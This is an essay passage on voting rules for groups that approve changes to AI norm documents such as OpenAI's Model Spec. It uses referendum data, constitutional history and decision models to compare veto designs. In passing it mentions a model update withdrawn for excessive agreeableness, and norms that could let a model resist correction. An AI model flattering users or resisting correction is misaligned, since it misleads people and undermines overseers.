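OpenAI describes the Spec as an evolving document in *our approach to the model spec* and says it is investing in this kind of public feedback. In the 2025 exercise, that feedback was advisory, so participants could prompt a change but no group of them could stop one.

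## How the arithmetic compares with real decisions

Constitutional referendums are a good test of these calculations because officials publish how each group voted. Australia's are especially useful because its constitution requires a national majority and a majority in at least four of the six states. Every referendum therefore shows which states would have used a veto if they had one.

### Forty-five proposals in Australia

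The Australian Electoral Commission lists 45 proposals that went to voters on 20 polling days between 1906 and 2023. Eight passed, five won a national majority but failed because too few states agreed, and 32 won neither a national majority nor enough states. No proposal has failed on the national requirement alone, since every proposal that won four or more states also won a national majority.

We can apply other rules to the same votes:

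| Rule | Proposals that pass |
|---|---|
| National majority only | 13 |
| National majority and three of six states | 11 |
| National majority and four of six states (the actual rule) | 8 |
| All six states | 7 |

In 1974 the government tried to adopt the second of these rules. Only New South Wales voted in favour, and the proposal lost with 48% of the national vote.

Replacing the actual rule with a veto for every state would have defeated just one more proposal, the 1910 amendment on state debts. Only 33% of voters in New South Wales, the largest state, supported it, while all the other states approved it. No proposal has won a majority in exactly four states.

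The requirement for four states had a greater effect. In 1946 the government asked for power to organise the marketing of farm products. The proposal won nationally by 48,093 votes out of about 4.2 million, and it carried New South Wales, Victoria and Western Australia. If 4,764 South Australians, about 0.1% of voters nationwide, had voted yes instead of no, it would have carried the fourth state it needed.

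The people who voted no in the three refusing states made up 14% of the national vote. In principle, 9% of voters could have blocked the proposal by supplying half the vote in each of the three smallest states. If every state had held a veto, half of Tasmania's voters, or 1.6% of the total, would have been enough.

The 1977 plan to hold elections for both houses of parliament on the same day was the most popular proposal ever to fail. It had 62.2% support nationally, with 71% in New South Wales but only 34% in Tasmania. Each state has the same number of senators, so voters in the small states may have wanted to protect the Senate's independence. Tasmanians approved three other amendments that day, so they were not opposed to all change.

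In 1946, by contrast, an amendment on social services passed in all six states with only 54.4% of the national vote. The outcomes differed because the states' support varied much less in 1946. It averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 4 points, while support for simultaneous elections in 1977 averaged 55.3% with a standard deviation of 13 points. The 1977 average is well below the national figure because the proposal did best in the larger states. With these numbers, the earlier formula for groups that differ gives a 40% chance that all six states consent to the social services amendment and an 8% chance for simultaneous elections. Nobody could have calculated these chances before the votes, since the spread comes from the results, but they show why seven or eight points of extra national support were not enough.

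### What the Australian states have in common

Even Tasmania has had tens of thousands of voters at each referendum, so chance differences in who votes would move its result by only a fraction of a percentage point. If the states disagree, it is because their voters hold different views.

The states' answers are also far from independent. Western Australia approved 23 of the 45 proposals, the most of any state, and Tasmania approved ten, the fewest. If each state had voted independently at its own approval rate, all six would have approved about one proposal in 400, but they all approved seven of the 45.

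Tasmania approved ten proposals, seven of which also won in every other state. If Tasmania alone had held a veto, extending it to each of the other five states would have stopped only three more proposals.

The next table compares the Australian record with two models. In both, each state approves 38% of proposals, the average across all states. In the first, the states answer independently. The second is the beta-binomial model from the earlier calculations, with a correlation of 0.38 between any two states' answers, as in the record.

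| States in favour | Actual proposals | Expected if states are independent | Expected with a correlation of 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 2.5 | 12.3 |
| 1 | 7 | 9.3 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 5 | 14.4 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 13 | 11.8 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.1 | 4.2 |

The independent model badly underestimates how often the states all agree or all refuse. Yet it comes close on the rule Australia uses, predicting that seven proposals would win at least four states, when eight did. Checking the model only against the number of amendments carried would therefore miss its error, even though it underestimates the pass rate under a six-state veto by a factor of about fifty.

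The correlated model does much better at the extremes but predicts 13.5 proposals with at least four states in favour. It cannot represent a stable division between particular states. It also treats the proposals as separate tests, although voters decided six of them on one day in May 1913. Queensland, South Australia and Western Australia narrowly approved all six, and the other three states narrowly rejected them all. Those six make up nearly half of the proposals with exactly three states in favour.

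National parties probably explain much of the correlation. Seven of the eight successful amendments had the support of both major parties, which campaign in every state. Recent results are even more one-sided, with eight of the nine proposals since 1984 failing in every state. A simple national majority rule would have rejected those eight too.

### Popular majorities and Swiss cantons

In Switzerland's double majority, twenty cantons count as one vote each and six count as half, for a total of 23.

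By 2020 the cantons had overruled a popular majority ten times in several hundred votes. The first was in 1866, when a proposal on weights and measures won 50.4% of the popular vote but only 9.5 of what were then 22 cantonal votes. The tenth was in November 2020, when an initiative to make Swiss companies liable for human-rights abuses and environmental damage abroad won 50.7% of the popular vote but 8.5 cantonal votes.

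So few defeats might suggest that the second majority is a minor hurdle. It matters a great deal when the smaller cantons lean the same way, as they do on Europe. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2024) lists the results of ten votes on European policy, four of which needed a majority of cantons:

| Vote | Yes votes nationally | Cantonal votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Free-trade agreement, 1972 | 72.5% | 22 of 22 |
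| Joining the European Economic Area, 1992 | 49.7% | 7 of 23 |
| Initiative to limit immigration, 2014 | 50.3% | 14.5 of 23 |
| Initiative to end free movement with the EU, 2020 | 38.3% | 3.5 of 23 |

The side that favoured closer ties voted yes in 1992 and no in 2014. It had 49.7% of the popular vote both times, but won only 7 cantonal votes in 1992 and 8.5 in 2014. Its opponents could win a comfortable majority of cantons with barely half of the voters, while it would have needed considerably more than half to do the same.

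In the same figures, Ticino, an Italian-speaking canton with about 4% of the population, voted against five European measures that the country approved between 2000 and 2019. The first was a package of agreements that 67.2% of voters nationwide accepted in 2000, but only 43% in Ticino. None of the five measures needed a majority of cantons, but if each had needed the consent of every canton, Ticino alone could have stopped them all. Ticino voted no too regularly for the results to be put down to chance, so a formula that gives every canton the same chance of consenting would be misleading here.

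Swiss politicians are arguing over which rule should apply to a new package of treaties with the EU. Marjanović (2026), in *EU-Deal vor die Urne*, explains that the double majority normally applies to constitutional amendments and popular initiatives. The government thinks a popular majority is enough for the treaties. In May 2026 a committee of the upper house, the Council of States, tried to settle this by tying the treaties to a constitutional amendment, which would automatically require a majority of the cantons as well.

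cash.ch's *Das Ständemehr zum EU-Paket wird zum Zankapfel* reports that legal experts are divided over whether the constitution requires a double majority for the treaties, as are parliament's committees. A separate popular initiative, the Kompass initiative, would require one. The Council of States rejected the government's plan by 23 votes to 17, with three abstentions, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate wants people and cantons to vote on EU deal*.

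In November 2026 the lower house's foreign affairs committee sided with the government by 15 votes to 10, two days after another of the house's committees had asked for the double majority. The full chamber is due to debate the package in December. According to cash.ch's *Federführende Nationalratskommission gegen Ständemehr beim EU-Paket*, the popular vote is not expected until 2028, and supporters of the treaties fear that requiring a cantonal majority would make them much harder to pass.

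The voting record gives them good reason to worry. It also makes this hard to treat as a purely legal question, because everyone can guess which side each rule would help. Organisers of a new body can avoid part of this problem by deciding which kinds of change need the groups' consent before anyone drafts a change.

### Thirteen American states

The Articles of Confederation gave each of the thirteen state legislatures a veto over amendments, whereas Australia and Switzerland don't give every group a veto over ordinary amendments. Congress could not tax, and in 1781, after borrowing heavily for the Revolutionary War, it asked the states to let it collect a 5% duty on imports. Rhode Island's legislature refused in November 1782, and Virginia then withdrew its consent.

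Congress tried again in 1783 with a weaker version. The duty would last for 25 years, Congress could spend the money only on war debts, and the states would appoint the collectors. By 1786 every state except New York had agreed in some form. New York offered its consent on conditions that Congress would not accept, and the amendment failed.

In the 1790 census, Rhode Island had less than 2% of the country's population and New York had about 9%. Madison almost certainly had Rhode Island in mind when he complained about the opposition of a majority of one sixtieth of the people.

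These defeats could happen even if every state agreed to most amendments. Suppose each of the thirteen independently agrees to an amendment with probability 12/13, or about 92%. All thirteen then agree only 35% of the time, so two such amendments both fail 42% of the time. For half of all amendments to pass, each state would have to agree 95% of the time.

New York also had a financial reason to refuse. It collected import duties at a busy port, including on goods bound for neighbouring states, and would keep that income if the amendment failed. Congress was running out of money in the 1780s, but New York was doing well under the existing rule, so it was under little of the pressure to compromise that Calhoun relied on.

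The Articles of Confederation were never amended. The delegates who wrote the Constitution in 1787 avoided the unanimity rule by providing that the new document would take effect once nine states ratified it.

### Two entities in Bosnia and Herzegovina

Thirteen vetoes make one refusal likely even among states that usually agree. Two can be enough if the groups want opposite things.

The peace agreement that ended the Bosnian war in 1995 divided the country into two entities. Most people in the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina are Bosniaks or Croats, and most in Republika Srpska are Serbs. The state parliament's lower house has 28 members from the Federation and 14 from Republika Srpska. A bill needs an overall majority that includes at least a third of the votes from each entity. If a majority lacks that third in either entity, the speaker and deputy speakers look for a compromise. If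 they find none, the majority can still pass the bill unless two thirds of either entity's members vote against it.

Ten of the 14 members from Republika Srpska can therefore defeat a bill that the other 32 members (76% of the house) support. Nineteen of the 28 members from the Federation can also defeat a bill.

On paper this rule is mild because it has only two groups and a low threshold. A bill can survive the final stage with support from five of the smaller entity's 14 members, whereas a majority threshold would require eight. But the low threshold helps only if some members break with the rest of their group. When the main parties in an entity all oppose a bill, it makes little difference whether the bill needs a third of the entity's members or half.

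The upper house also has vetoes. It has five Bosniak, five Croat and five Serb delegates, and it can't meet unless at least three from each group attend. Three delegates from any one group can stop all its business by staying away, much as absent states once did in the Congress of the Confederation.

In the first years after the war, the parliament could not agree even on the state's basic symbols and laws. The High Representative, an international official who oversees the peace agreement, imposed a citizenship law in December 1997 and a national flag two months later. This bypassed the deadlock but may also have weakened the incentive to compromise, since a party could refuse and leave an outsider responsible for the result.

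On questions such as how much power the central state should have, each entity is more likely to reject a bill if the other approves it, so fewer bills pass than multiplying their separate approval rates would predict.

### Notes that never appear on X

Community Notes, through which users of X add context to posts, produces far more decisions than any legislature. Its algorithm places each rater on a continuous scale of opinion rather than in a fixed group. A note still needs support from people who usually disagree, so the aim is similar to that of a concurrence rule.

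The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research organisation, examined about 1.76 million notes written between January 2021 and March 2025 and found that more than 90% never appeared publicly. The share of English notes that did appear fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025.

More than nine notes in ten are not rated helpful, but some of them fall short because few people rated them, not because opposing groups rejected them. A note needs at least five ratings before the algorithm can call it helpful, and many notes attract little attention. When a note has few ratings, the algorithm also pulls its estimate of the note's helpfulness toward zero, for the same reason that Polis smooths its approval rates. A note can therefore remain below the cut-off even if its first few raters all like it.

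If only 40% of notes receive enough ratings for a proper test, and a fifth of those win support from both sides, 8% of all notes appear. The same share would appear if every note received enough ratings but only 8% won that support. Recruiting more raters could raise the share to as much as 20% in the first case but wouldn't change it in the second. X's "needs more ratings" status doesn't separate the two cases, because it covers both notes that few people have rated and notes on which many raters disagree.

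Telling them apart requires looking at the success rate among notes with a similar, large number of ratings. Even that comparison has a problem, because notes on prominent and divisive posts tend to attract the most raters.

### The proposals that nobody makes

The main reason to be cautious about pass rates is that all these records leave out changes that people wanted but never put to a vote because they expected to lose. Suppose drafters have 100 ideas that most people support, but only 40 would pass in every group. If the drafters cannot tell which 40, they put all 100 to a vote, and 40% pass.

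Now suppose the drafters can predict each result correctly 90% of the time, and drop any idea they expect to fail. They bring forward 36 of the 40 acceptable ideas and six of the 60 others. The official record then contains 42 proposals, of which 36 passed, a success rate of 86%. It contains only six defeats, and would contain fewer if the drafters predicted more accurately. But the rule has prevented 64 changes, including four that would have passed if the drafters had proposed them.

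Drafters can also rewrite a proposal until every group accepts it. The amendment then counts as a success, even if the concessions removed most of what its supporters wanted. Congress tried this with the weaker import duty of 1783, and we know about the concessions only because it had already published the stronger version.

Comparing places with different rules can help, but the places may also differ in other ways. Australian state constitutions can change without a double majority, and voters in New South Wales have approved a larger share of state proposals than the country has of federal ones. Kildea (2025) cites legal scholar Anne Twomey's suggestion that state governments may have been more careful about what they put to voters. He also cites an explanation based on the rules and politics of federal referendums, which require a double majority and can set one level of government against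 another. Both explanations could be true, and the success rates alone cannot show how much each contributes.

Australia's national governments have not screened out every likely failure, since 37 of their 45 proposals lost. A government may misjudge the voters, or hold a referendum to keep an election promise. But governments do drop some proposals before a vote. In 2013 the parliament passed the legislation for a vote on federal funding of local councils, but the government then decided not to hold it, so that proposal is not among the 45.

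This also limits what we can learn from the re-scored Australian votes. The seven proposals that won every state were put to voters under a rule that required only four. If all six states had held a veto, governments might have worked harder to win over Tasmania and succeeded more often, or given up on amendments that later passed. Community Notes has the opposite bias, because writing a note takes little effort and its author loses almost nothing if it fails. Constitutional drafters who proposed amendments as freely would have a much lower success rate under the same rule.

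An organiser who wants to know what a concurrence rule prevents therefore needs more than vote totals. The most useful addition is a list of the drafts people abandoned and, for each one, the group they expected to refuse it.

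## How to choose the number of groups

An existing body can review its abandoned drafts, but the organisers of a new one have to choose the number of groups in advance. The minority they want to protect sets the minimum, and the chance they want to give a popular change of passing sets the maximum. If any numbers meet both limits, the organisers can compare the drawbacks of each. If none do, they need to divide the members differently or use a different rule.

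### The minority that needs a veto

The organisers should start by naming the people they want to protect and estimating their share of the population. With the usual in-group threshold, a minority can block a change by itself only if it makes up at least half of at least one group.

With k equal groups, the blocking share is 1/(2k), so a minority with a share m of the population needs at least 1/(2m) groups to block a decision, if all its members are in the same group. A 10% minority needs five groups, and a 6% minority needs nine (1/0.12 is about 8.3, rounded up).

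If a minority is smaller than half and spread evenly, dividing the delegates into more large groups won't give it a veto, because it will be a minority in every group. Small random groups can give it a veto by chance. With 40% of the 945 delegates opposed, 45 random groups of 21 almost always included one that refused. With only 20% opposed, the chance of that is about 4%. But this luck helps any opposition of the same size, whether or not it has much to lose.

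Most real minorities fall between these extremes, and few vote as one. If a share c of the minority is in its main group and a share u of those members would vote no, the condition becomes:

k ≥ 1/(2 · m · c · u)

With c and u both at 80%, a 10% minority needs eight equal groups instead of five. The organisers then have to check that the new partition still keeps the minority together, since more boundaries can easily split it.

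Unequal groups can often give a minority a veto while blocking fewer popular changes than equal groups would. A minority has a veto in any group that includes all its members and is at most twice its size, so two groups are enough if one meets this condition and the other contains everyone else. For example, a 6% minority has a veto if the population is divided into groups of 12% and 88%. Equal groups would have to number at least nine to give it the same veto. If each group consents to 95% of popular changes, independently of the other groups, two groups pass 90% of them and nine pass only 63%.

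Protecting each additional minority requires one more group. Organisers who know whom they want to protect can therefore keep the number of groups low, and a large number of equal groups makes most sense when they can't predict where serious objections will come from. But an unequal partition gives everyone in the small group extra voting power, including people who don't belong to the minority. Somebody also has to decide which minorities deserve a group, and that can go very badly, as Calhoun's choice of groups shows.

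### The chance a popular change should have

Next, the organisers decide how often a broadly supported change should pass. They need a definition of broad support, such as 70% of the whole population, and an estimate of how often each group consents to changes with that much support. The estimate should exclude unpopular proposals, because those are supposed to fail and including them would make the groups look more obstructive than they are.

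If T is the target and P is the group pass probability, independent groups meet the target when P^k is at least T. This gives:

k ≤ log T / log P

For a target of 75% and a group pass probability of 0.95, the result is 5.6, so the largest number is five.

| Group pass probability | Largest k for a 50% target | Largest k for a 75% target | Largest k for a 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 | 1 | none |
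| 0.90 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.98 | 34 | 14 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 28 | 10 |

The limit is higher if the groups tend to consent to the same proposals, and a small sample of voters can lower it.

The maximum number of groups is very sensitive to the estimated consent rate. If a group has voted on fifty popular changes and consented to about 95% of them, the standard error is three percentage points. Changing the rate by one standard error either way moves the limit to as few as 3 groups or as many as 14. I would not trust a limit of five calculated from a record that short, and a cautious organiser would start near the bottom of the range.

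Sometimes a minority needs more groups than the target allows. Suppose a minority makes up 12% of the population, is all in one group, and four fifths of its members would vote together. For those votes to be a majority of the group, there must be more than 1/(2 × 0.12 × 0.8), or about 5.2, equal groups, which means at least six. But a 75% target with a group pass probability of 0.95 allows only five. The organisers can instead put the minority in a group with 19% of the population and divide everyone else into two groups. The minority then makes up 63% of its group, and the four fifths who vote together make up just over half.

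If all three groups consent 95% of the time, 86% of popular changes pass. The minority's group will probably refuse more often than the others, since that is why it wanted a veto. But even if it consents only 85% of the time, 77% of popular changes pass, which still meets the target.

### What each extra group buys

Between the smallest and largest acceptable numbers, the organisers can compare what they gain and lose at each step. These figures assume equal, independent groups that each consent to 95% of popular changes:

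| Groups (k) | Smallest share that can block | Chance that a popular change passes | Expected attempts until it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 1.05 |
| 2 | 25% | 90% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 10% | 77% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5% | 60% | 1.7 |
| 20 | 2.5% | 36% | 2.8 |

Going from two groups to five lowers the blocking share by 15 points and the chance of passage by 13. Going from five to twenty lowers the blocking share by only another 7.5 points and the chance of passage by 41. The first few added groups lower the blocking share much more for each point of passage lost, because the blocking share falls quickly at first and then has little further to fall.

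This comparison suits organisers who want to protect minorities of many different sizes. A single named minority gets the whole benefit at one particular number of groups. For example, a concentrated 10% minority can't block a change until there are five equal groups, and adding more groups after that only makes change harder.

### How long a refused change would wait

A rejected change can be proposed again. If each attempt independently has the same chance P of success, a change needs 1/P attempts on average. How long that takes depends on how often the body votes, and existing AI norm documents give a rough idea of a realistic schedule.

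OpenAI revises its Model Spec several times a year. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list revisions on 12 September, 27 October and 18 December 2025 and on 18 August 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports the next one, on 29 October 2026. The gaps between these revisions are 45, 52, 243 and 72 days, an average of 103 days. OpenAI also published a version in February 2025 and said then it would stop writing a blog post for every update, so a count based on announcements may miss some.

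Anthropic has revised its constitution far less often. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) dates the original to May 2023 and its much longer successor to January 2026, a gap of 32 months. A Harvard panel was still discussing the January text in September, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). Anthropic calls the constitution a "living document" and expects to consult outside experts on future versions, according to TechInformed, so the next gap may be shorter. Anthropic revises its usage policy, which governs what people may do with Claude, more often than the constitution but less often than the other document. Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* reports that the version taking effect in November 2026 came more than a year after the previous one.

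If the groups voted only when the developer issued a revision, each failure would cost one gap. The average extra wait is therefore (1/P − 1) times the gap:

| Groups (k) | Extra wait with a revision every 103 days | Extra wait with a revision every 32 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 days | 3.5 months |
| 5 | 30 days | 9.5 months |
| 10 | 69 days | 1.8 years |
| 20 | 184 days | 4.8 years |

OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead. With twenty groups, the average wait would be six months, and many changes would be out of date by the time they passed. On these assumptions, twelve is the largest number of groups that keeps the average wait under three months. With a document that changes as rarely as Anthropic's, even five groups would cause long delays unless the organisers held votes between revisions.

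The assumption that attempts are independent is weak. A group that refused a change in August for a good reason will probably refuse the same change in October. In the worst case, 77% of changes pass on the first attempt and the other 23% face a group that will never agree. The first-attempt success rate still matches the table, but trying again achieves nothing. Repetition helps only if the drafters improve the text or people change their minds.

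A revision also contains many changes. If ten changes go to five groups separately, and each has a 77% chance of passing, seven or eight will pass on average. The chance that all ten pass is 8% if their results are independent. Passing only some of them could leave gaps in the document, and some revisions can't sensibly pass in part, such as OpenAI's October 2026 reorganisation of the whole Spec around five values. But if the organisers offer a revision as one package, a group that objects to one item must either reject everything or accept something it dislikes.

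Not every change needs a vote, however. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October text with its predecessor and found many line edits and new examples, but judged the two documents philosophically and practically similar. The August revision made some substantive changes, but it also removed outdated guidance and made copy edits. Organisers who exempt that kind of editing would hold far fewer votes than the number of revisions suggests. They would need someone the groups trust to decide what counts as editing, since a small change of wording can alter a norm.

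A vote on the text does not necessarily control the model either. According to its release notes, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress. It expanded the Spec's guidance on mental health 24 days later. If groups could veto only the document, a developer could change the model's behaviour first and leave the groups to debate how to describe the change.

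### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of deciding

A target of 75% is still a judgement. Buchanan and Tullock offered a way to derive a voting rule from costs instead, and we can adapt their method to choose the number of groups.

When more members of a body have to agree before it acts, each person expects to lose less from other people's decisions, such as a tax for road repairs that she doesn't want, but agreement takes more time and effort. The best rule minimizes the total of these expected losses and the time and effort needed to agree. When people choose the rule, they don't yet know which side of future votes they will be on, so each has a reason to care about both.

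Here is a simple version for groups. Suppose a body faces equal numbers of useful and harmful changes. Each group independently consents to a useful change with probability 0.95 and to a harmful one with probability 0.7. A useful change is worth 1 and a harmful one costs L. The average value of one of each is then:

0.95^k − L · 0.7^k

Each additional group stops some harmful changes, but also some useful ones. The number is best when adding another group would do more harm than good.

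| Cost of a harmful change (L) | Best number of groups | Chance that a useful change passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 90% |
| 1 | 6 | 74% |
| 3 | 10 | 60% |
| 10 | 14 | 49% |
| 100 | 21 | 34% |

Making the harm ten times worse raises the best number of groups by only seven or eight. After the first several vetoes, few harmful changes get through, so the next veto mostly stops useful ones. Under these assumptions, even organisers who are very worried about harmful changes have little reason to use forty or fifty groups.

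The calculation works only for harms that any group might notice and reject. If a change hurts one minority and everyone else is indifferent or pleased, adding groups that don't contain that minority won't stop it; the minority needs a way to veto the change.

Dougherty, Edward and Ragan (2013), in *The Value of Formalism*, extend Buchanan and Tullock's argument to populations made up of different groups. In their model, all 100 voters vote together, no group has a veto, and the question is how many yes votes to require. The voters belong to three groups of 35, 30 and 35. One group tends to lose from a proposal, another to gain, and the middle group to come out even. Voters also make random errors in judging how a proposal will affect them.

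For a single proposal, expected losses fall to almost nothing once the rule requires more than about 55 yes votes, because the proposal then hardly ever passes. This threshold is nearly the same for every group, even though members of the group that tends to lose have more at stake.

The results change when drafters can return with a better proposal after each failure. In the simulations every round has a small cost, and everyone's expected gain rises from one round to the next:

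| How quickly proposals improve | Best threshold for a typical voter | Best threshold for the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|
| By the same amount each round | 95 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| By less and less each round | 82 of 100 | 88 of 100 |

If proposals improve steadily from round to round, even unanimity takes only about eight rounds, so waiting for wide agreement adds little burden. If the improvement slows, unanimity can take about 60 rounds. When Dougherty and colleagues make each round ten times as burdensome, the best thresholds are much lower. The choice of how many groups to have therefore depends a great deal on whether drafters can usually fix what a group objected to. If they can, the body can give more groups a veto than if it keeps receiving the same refusal.

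In one of two cases found to go against the usual pattern, each new draft helps two of the groups and hurts the third, which has half the voters. Between 40 and 50 required votes, a stricter rule increases expected losses, because collecting the last few votes takes more drafts and each draft leaves the losing group worse off. A concurrence rule avoids this if the losing group has its own veto, since drafters then can't win other voters' support by hurting it.

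In the other case, the group with half the voters consistently overestimates how much proposals will hurt it. The strictest rules then reject many proposals that would benefit everybody. A concurrence rule is, if anything, more exposed to this problem, because one misinformed group can defeat a change, and each new veto adds another group whose mistakes can do so. Explaining a proposal well to five groups may improve its chances more than merging them into four.

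Dougherty and colleagues assume that voters judge each proposal honestly and that drafts improve on their own. In practice, a group may refuse a good draft because it expects a better offer. Such holdouts would make each extra veto more harmful and lower the best number of groups.

*On the Optimal Majority Rule* focuses on the harm from delay in a committee that considers randomly generated proposals one after another and adopts the first that wins enough votes. Requiring unanimity makes the committee wait too long, while a low threshold makes it accept poor proposals. The best threshold is the probability that a given member gets more than the average benefit from a proposal, which in the model is the same for every proposal.

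Suppose the committee is large and each member votes yes if she gains more from the current proposal than she expects from waiting. If a proposal's average benefit equals the value of waiting, the members who vote for it are those who gain more than the average. A better proposal wins more votes and a worse one wins fewer, so if the threshold equals the share of members who vote for this average proposal, the committee accepts the proposals worth accepting.

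If gains and losses are symmetrical around the average, half the members do better than average and a simple majority rule is best. But if a typical proposal gives 90 of 100 members one point each and takes five points from each of the other ten, the average gain is 0.4 points. Ninety members get more than that, so the best threshold is 90%. Heavy losses for a few people therefore justify a strict rule even when the only aim is to maximise the average benefit.

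With five equal groups, 10% of the population can also block a change, but only if they are all in the same group. If the same 10% lose each time, a group in which they form a majority protects them without giving every other 10% a veto. If different people lose each time, no fixed division into groups will reliably put them together, and an overall supermajority protects them better. The formula can't be used to choose between these two rules because it assigns every member the same probability.

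### Permanent changes and harmful norms

All these losses depend on how long a mistake lasts. The harm from a bad change lasts a few months if the body can repeal it at the next revision, but may last indefinitely if it can't. In the simple model with useful and harmful changes, if the loss from a harmful change rises from 0.5 to 10 because the change is permanent, the best number of groups rises from 4 to 14.

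The main argument for near-unanimity on irreversible changes is that a useful change that is voted down can return next year, with the body losing only the benefit of having had it sooner, while a permanent mistake can't be undone. The economist Knut Wicksell favoured near-unanimity in 1896, and the slower-improving case in Dougherty and colleagues' simulations supports his view even without permanent losses.

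Many changes to an AI model's norms are easy to undo. For example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it had made the model too agreeable. Changes are much harder to undo if they let a model help with weapons, take irreversible actions on its own, or resist correction. Organisers can therefore use different numbers of groups for different kinds of norms.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already sorts its instructions by who can override them, which would help in choosing the number of groups. Root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, mostly forbid behaviour that could contribute to catastrophes, cause direct physical harm or break the law. Users can override guidelines on matters such as tone just by asking for something different. Someone outvoted on a guideline can therefore usually still get the behaviour she wants, so a single group and a simple majority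 are probably enough. Someone outvoted on a root rule can't, so the case for several vetoes is much stronger.

But norms can move between levels. According to Infobae, the October 2026 revision made controlling side effects a user-level principle. In the 2025 Spec, users and developers could explicitly override principles at that level. If changing a root rule required the consent of five groups and changing a user-level norm required only one, drafters could move a root rule to the user level and then rewrite it with one group's consent. Moving a norm to a lower level should require the same consent as changing it at its current level.

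A second trap is that a concurrence rule makes changes hard to repeal. A change that passes becomes the existing norm, and one group that likes it can then veto its repeal, even if the other four regret it. A change that is technically easy to undo may therefore be permanent in practice, unless the organisers require fewer groups to repeal a recent change than to pass it.

The case against many vetoes is strongest when the existing norm is doing harm. The October 2025 revision extended the Spec's guidance on self-harm to signs of delusions and mania. If the revision had needed the consent of several groups and one had refused, the old guidance would have stayed in place until the next revision, 52 days later, and people in distress would have suffered as a result. Such harm can be as permanent as the harm from a bad change, so a rule that treats inaction as the safe choice is wrong in these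 cases.

The minority that the organisers meant to protect may be the people harmed by an existing norm. With five groups, a 10% minority may be able to block a change that would hurt it, but it needs the consent of all the other groups to change a norm that already hurts it. If the minority mainly objects to existing norms, extra vetoes make its position worse.

It therefore matters where the starting text came from. Abiri objects that Anthropic alone decided what its constitution says, and calls for institutions with democratic authority over such documents. He points out that the constitution the public helped write in Anthropic's 2023 experiment overlapped with the company's own by only about half. If a new body adopted a company's text and then required five groups to approve every change, it would entrench norms that those groups had never accepted, because any one group could block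 a change that the other four wanted.

The organisers can avoid this by putting the starting text through the same vote as later changes. Any norms that fail don't deserve such strong protection yet. For those norms, it makes sense to begin with one or two groups and add further vetoes only after every group has consented to a version.

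## How to change the rule when many groups must be kept

Organisers sometimes can't limit themselves to two or three groups. They may have promised nine regions a say of their own, and no region may be willing to merge with its neighbour. They can then keep the groups and change what happens when one refuses consent. Every such change makes it easier for the body to act but takes protection away from somebody, so the organisers need to know who loses it.

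### Allowing some groups to be outvoted

Under an m-of-k rule, a change needs only m of the k groups. If each group consents independently with probability P, the chance that a change passes is:

P(at least m consent) = Σ C(k, j) · P^j · (1 − P)^(k−j), summed over j from m to k

At least k − m + 1 groups must refuse a change to block it, so the blocking share with equal groups and simple majorities is (k − m + 1)/(2k). The next table covers nine groups that each consent to 80% of proposals, either independently or with the correlation of 1/6 used earlier.

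| Consents required | Chance of passing, independent | Chance of passing, correlation 1/6 | Smallest share that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 13% | 31% | 5.6% |
| 8 of 9 | 44% | 54% | 11.1% |
| 7 of 9 | 74% | 71% | 16.7% |
| 6 of 9 | 91% | 82% | 22.2% |

Allowing one refusal more than triples a proposal's chance of passing when the nine groups decide independently, because exactly one of them refuses 30% of the time. It helps less when the groups tend to decide alike, since refusals then tend to come several at a time.

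If only eight of the nine groups must consent, however, no group can stop a change alone, even if all its members oppose it. The group that refuses most often loses the most, and it is probably the one that needed a veto. Suppose a minority's group consents to 40% of changes and the other eight to 90% each, all independently. Requiring eight consents instead of nine raises the chance of passage from 17% to 58%, but 43% of the changes that the minority's group rejects now pass. The organisers can avoid this by requiring that group's consent and that of any seven of the other eight, much as the UN Security Council combines five vetoes with a required number of votes. If each of the nine groups independently consents to 80% of changes, this rule passes 40% of them, compared with 44% under the plain eight-of-nine rule.

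Unlike a full concurrence rule, an m-of-k rule also lets a change pass without a majority of the whole population, unless it requires one separately, as Australia's does.

An m-of-k rule also loses the guarantee that splitting groups can never help a change pass. Suppose a rule requires three quarters of the groups, and two groups out of four are in favour, so the change fails. If the organisers split each supporting group into three groups that are also in favour, six groups out of eight consent and the change passes, although nobody has changed their mind. Whoever can redraw the groups can therefore get a change passed as well as block one.

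If the partition is secure, though, requiring a fixed fraction of the groups to consent keeps the rule from moving toward unanimity as groups are added. If three quarters must consent, and each group independently consents 80% of the time, the chance of passage is 80% with eight groups, 80% with twenty and 84% with forty. If all forty had to consent, it would be about 0.01%. The blocking share falls from 19% to 14% over the same range and never goes below 12.5%. A fixed fraction works only if the typical group consents more often than the fraction requires. If each group consents 70% of the time, adding many more groups makes passage less likely.

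### Counting only strong opposition

The organisers can instead keep every veto and lower the level of support required within each group. Suppose again that support averages 60% across groups, with a standard deviation of 10 points. With nine independent groups and a threshold of 50%, a change passes 21% of the time. Lowering the threshold to 45% raises this to 54%, and lowering it to 40% raises it to 81%.

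The gain is so large because most refusals are narrow. In this model, about six out of seven refusing groups have support between 40% and 50%. Lowering the threshold to 40% overrides those groups and keeps the vetoes of the others. The blocking share rises only from 5.6% to 6.7%.

With a lower threshold, however, a minority must make up a larger share of its group to have a veto. In the selection procedure, a minority with 12% of the population had a veto in a group with 19% of the population if four fifths of the minority voted together. At a threshold of 40%, opponents must make up 60% of the group, so the same four fifths would no longer have a veto. The organisers would have to shrink the group to 16% of the population to restore it.

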